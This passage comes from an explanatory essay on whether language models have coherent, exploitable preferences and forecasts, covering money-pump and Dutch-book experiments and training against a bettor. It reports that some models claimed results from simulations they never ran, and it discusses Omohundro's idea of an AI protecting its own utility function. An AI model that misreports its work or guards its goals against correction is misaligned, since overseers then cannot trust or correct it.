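Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets, four of the five models had consistent rankings, which were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets. Averaging can produce a consistent ranking because biases cancel out. If a model picks A over B 95 per cent of the time when A comes first and 25 per cent when A comes second, the average is 60 per cent. That looks like a mild preference for A, but the model's preference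 isn't mild in either order.

This helps explain Buchanan and Foster's high scores, since they also averaged over both orders. Comparing two numbers is probably also easier than comparing disloyalty with physical harm. The two studies of moral choices are harder to reconcile. If models switch between consistent rankings, their choices should fit a mixture of rankings, but 47 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets do not. The studies used different models and questions, and a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking and still fail an exact test. So switching may be part of the explanation for some models, but is unlikely to be the whole explanation for all of them.

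Even if a model's preferences are consistent when averaged over different orders and wordings, a trader could still exploit it, because he can choose the order and wording of each offer.

### Would a model work for what it prefers?

An agent could rank outcomes consistently but barely act on that ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a scale of utilities to each model's answers. The scales correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

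Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low on the model's own scale. Other language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcome. The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

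The models could do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort to the prompt, the resulting entries won 76.8 per cent of the time. The models also didn't ignore prizes altogether, since entries that would win funding for something plainly harmful beat entries with no prize only 40.5 per cent of the time.

Omohundro's AI not only ranks outcomes but also spends resources to bring about the ones it prefers and to protect its utility function. A model like those in this experiment might state that it would rather keep its current preferences but do nothing to protect them. It might also agree that a money pump was making it worse off and not try to stop it.

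But the models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and writing a better essay is very different from defending one's goals. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and colleagues where models' preferences did show up in the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

For beliefs, researchers can calculate exactly how much a trader could win. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. The ranges combine into 14 events, such as "in the lowest range" or "in either of the middle two", excluding the impossible and certain events. Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation. A program then found the bets that would make the largest guaranteed profit at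 those probabilities.

In one case, a model gave a 40 per cent chance to the range just below zero, 38.33 per cent to the range just above it, and 81.67 per cent to the two together. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 78.33 per cent. A trader could buy a ticket paying £1 on each range from the model, for 78.33p together, and sell it a £1 ticket on the combined range for 81.67p. Anything he won on the first two tickets he would owe on the third, so he would keep just over 3p whatever happened. Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the total staked, which here is £3, and get about 0.011.

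They repeated the exercise for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to GPT-OSS-120B's questions, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of these remarks raised the guaranteed profit, some about tenfold. One of the most damaging was "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The same remark came with every question, so if it pulled the model's answers for both an event and its opposite towards 70 per cent, the model would pay up to £1.40 for two tickets that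 together return £1.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of the questions, so random errors were not what made it exploitable, and averaging its answers helped only a little. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the profit from exploiting it fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. The single prompt gave the model no new information about the stock, but the model could now make its answers consistent with each other. This agrees with Rabinowicz's view that exploitation comes from making decisions separately. Andrews and Sarkar tried this only with GPT-OSS-120B.

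Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference in three other models. They used 30 groups of related questions about future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain rating. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they could construct Dutch books in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and type of question. When they asked related questions in the same chat, the figure fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4.

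Incoherence may do little damage unless someone is betting against the model. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studied predictive models other than chatbots, whose present forecasts disagreed with the forecasts they should expect to make after seeing more data. If the two differ by a proportion D, a trader can guarantee a gain of at most D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth, or about 9 per cent when D is 0.1. The disagreement also changed which data the models chose to collect, but the harm this did depended mainly on how accurate their predictions were. An agent that expects to meet no traders might therefore benefit more from making its forecasts more accurate than from making them agree.

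### Is the incoherence built in?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks language models cannot avoid being exploitable. A model calculates a probability for each word that could come next, then outputs the most likely word or picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that this process is quite different from working out which action has the highest expected value.

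In his example, the model is unsure which ranking of A, B and C should guide its answer.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model gives A a probability of 60 per cent, because the rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60 per cent. For the same reason, it gives B 60 per cent against C, and C 60 per cent against A. A model that always outputs the most likely answer will therefore pay for all three swaps in a money pump. A model that draws its answers at random can contradict itself even if there are only two possible rankings. An expected-utility maximizer with similar uncertainty would average each option's value over the possibilities, and these averages can't form a cycle.

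The argument works only if the model is seriously uncertain about the ranking. If the model gave one ranking a probability of more than half, its most likely answer to every question would agree with that ranking. Goldstein expects such uncertainty to be common, because a model that predicts text well has to spread its probability over many continuations. He also assumes that an ideally rational model would give matching probabilities to questions with related meanings. An actual model may not do this, but it would then be incoherent for a different reason.

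Dragonevskiy proves a related result about training. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it, each in a recognisable style. A model that learned to predict this text perfectly might give the claim a 60 per cent chance when a question resembled the first author's style and 40 per cent when it resembled the second's. A trader could ask in both styles, buy a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true for 40p, sell an identical one for 60p, and keep 20p whether or not the claim was true. More data would not help, because the model would already be doing what its training rewarded.

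Goldstein himself considers the best reply to his argument, which is that his examples put each question in a separate conversation. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, so once it has chosen A over B and B over C, the most likely continuation for a capable model may be to choose A over C. The results from single chats support this. Goldstein suggests that each conversation might be thought of as a separate agent, perhaps one that resembles a resolute chooser. Written reasoning strengthens the reply. After writing "0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 =", a model should assign almost all of its probability to one continuation.

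This reply answers the claim that language models can never be coherent, but traders can still exploit differences between conversations. If a company's AI draws on the same funds in thousands of separate conversations, a trader can buy in one and sell in another. The blocking rules had the same weakness when copies of an AI didn't share their lists. Filbry and colleagues recommend giving AI scientists an explicit record of their beliefs to carry between conversations, which would help to prevent this.

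Goldstein sees a possible benefit in this weakness, since people might use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI. That plan would fail against an AI that had repaired its own preferences as Omohundro predicted, and it might also fail against one that had not but kept good notes.

### Who does the correcting?

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, pointed out that language models can be exploited in both of these ways and proposed repairs. Here researchers, rather than the models themselves, identified the weakness and suggested the remedy. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites this work in a review of attempts to measure and improve models' rationality.

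Andrews also describes a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, who tested models against the four axioms of expected utility theory. They found widespread violations, but considerably fewer when models reasoned more before answering. The model does this reasoning itself, though usually because a designer or user has set it to. The reasoning may improve one answer without changing the process that would produce the same inconsistency in the next conversation.

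Filbry and colleagues show that reasoning can make language models' beliefs more accurate but can also mislead. Their models had to identify a fictional protein from the results of a series of experiments. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon drifted far from the correct ones. With reasoning, their probabilities were almost exactly right in a simple version of the task. A harder version required a computer simulation. The models recognised this, but some reported the results of simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, its probabilities were close to correct. An AI that checked its own preferences by reasoning alone might likewise report a search for cycles that it hadn't carried out.

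Training can remove inconsistencies that nobody set out to remove. Andrews, Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts also became harder to exploit. That fits Yudkowsky's expectation that powerful machines will look coherent, but the model didn't have to examine or rewrite itself to become more coherent.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained a small language model to be less exploitable. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. He trained one version only to answer factual questions, and another on the same questions with a penalty for every sure profit that an ideal bettor could make against it. The bettor looked for claims where the model's probabilities for the claim and its negation didn't add up to 100%, and for claims whose probability changed with the format of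 the question.

| Experiment | Training | Typical sure profit from a claim and its negation | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Facts only | 0.331 | Average 86% |
| First | Facts and bettor | 0.003 | Average 79% |
| Second | Facts only | 0.282 | Average 83% |
| Second | Facts, bettor and a penalty for inaccurate probabilities | 0.0015 | Average 85% |

In the first experiment, half the runs with the bettor collapsed. Some of these models gave every claim a probability of about 50 per cent. Others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but bore little relation to the truth. Both strategies defeat the bettor, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation still add up to 100 per cent. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also penalised the model for giving inaccurate probabilities to claims he knew to be true or false, and eight of the ten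 runs met his standard for stability.

The accuracy penalty accounted for part of the improvement. Without the bettor, it reduced the profit from negations to 0.118, but only the bettor reduced how often answers changed with the format of the question. The method was less reliable in a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed.

An agent repairing its preferences could fail in the same way, by becoming indifferent between all its options. It would then escape every money pump, just as the collapsed models escaped the bettor by answering 50 per cent to everything. Dragonevskiy could correct his models by training them on facts, but there is no list of correct preferences to train an agent on.

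Designers can also install preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster describe a model's attitude to risk with the utility function

utility = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, β was about 0.009. By this formula, an investment with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 has a utility of about 3.7, and one with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30 has a utility of about 1. The model should therefore prefer the safer investment. Buchanan and Foster then trained it towards a β of 0.0001, which makes the riskier one better, by about 9.9 to 6.0. Its choices closely matched the target. The result resembles what Omohundro predicted, but the researchers chose the utility function, and the training did not depend on whether the original model would have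 wanted it.

| Method | Who decides to use it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking related questions together | Whoever writes the prompt | The answers in that conversation |
| More reasoning | Usually a designer or user | The answers in that conversation |
| Training against a bettor | The designer | The model's parameters |
| Training towards a chosen utility function | The designer | The model's parameters |

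### Has a model ever noticed?

None of these researchers describes a model that noticed someone exploiting it and then changed how it made choices. But their experiments gave models little opportunity to do so. The models generally had nothing of their own to lose, often answered each question with no memory of the others, and could not edit their own parameters. Omohundro's prediction concerns a system that understands how it works and can change itself, so these results are weak evidence against it.

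An experiment like Chu and Chu's would be a closer test if the subject were an AI agent with a budget, a memory of its trades and permission to rewrite its own instructions. After losing money to a pump, the agent might carry on as before, add a rule against such trades, or change its ranking of the goods. To tell a new rule from a new ranking, the experimenter could offer the same goods to a copy with the new instructions but no record of the earlier trades.
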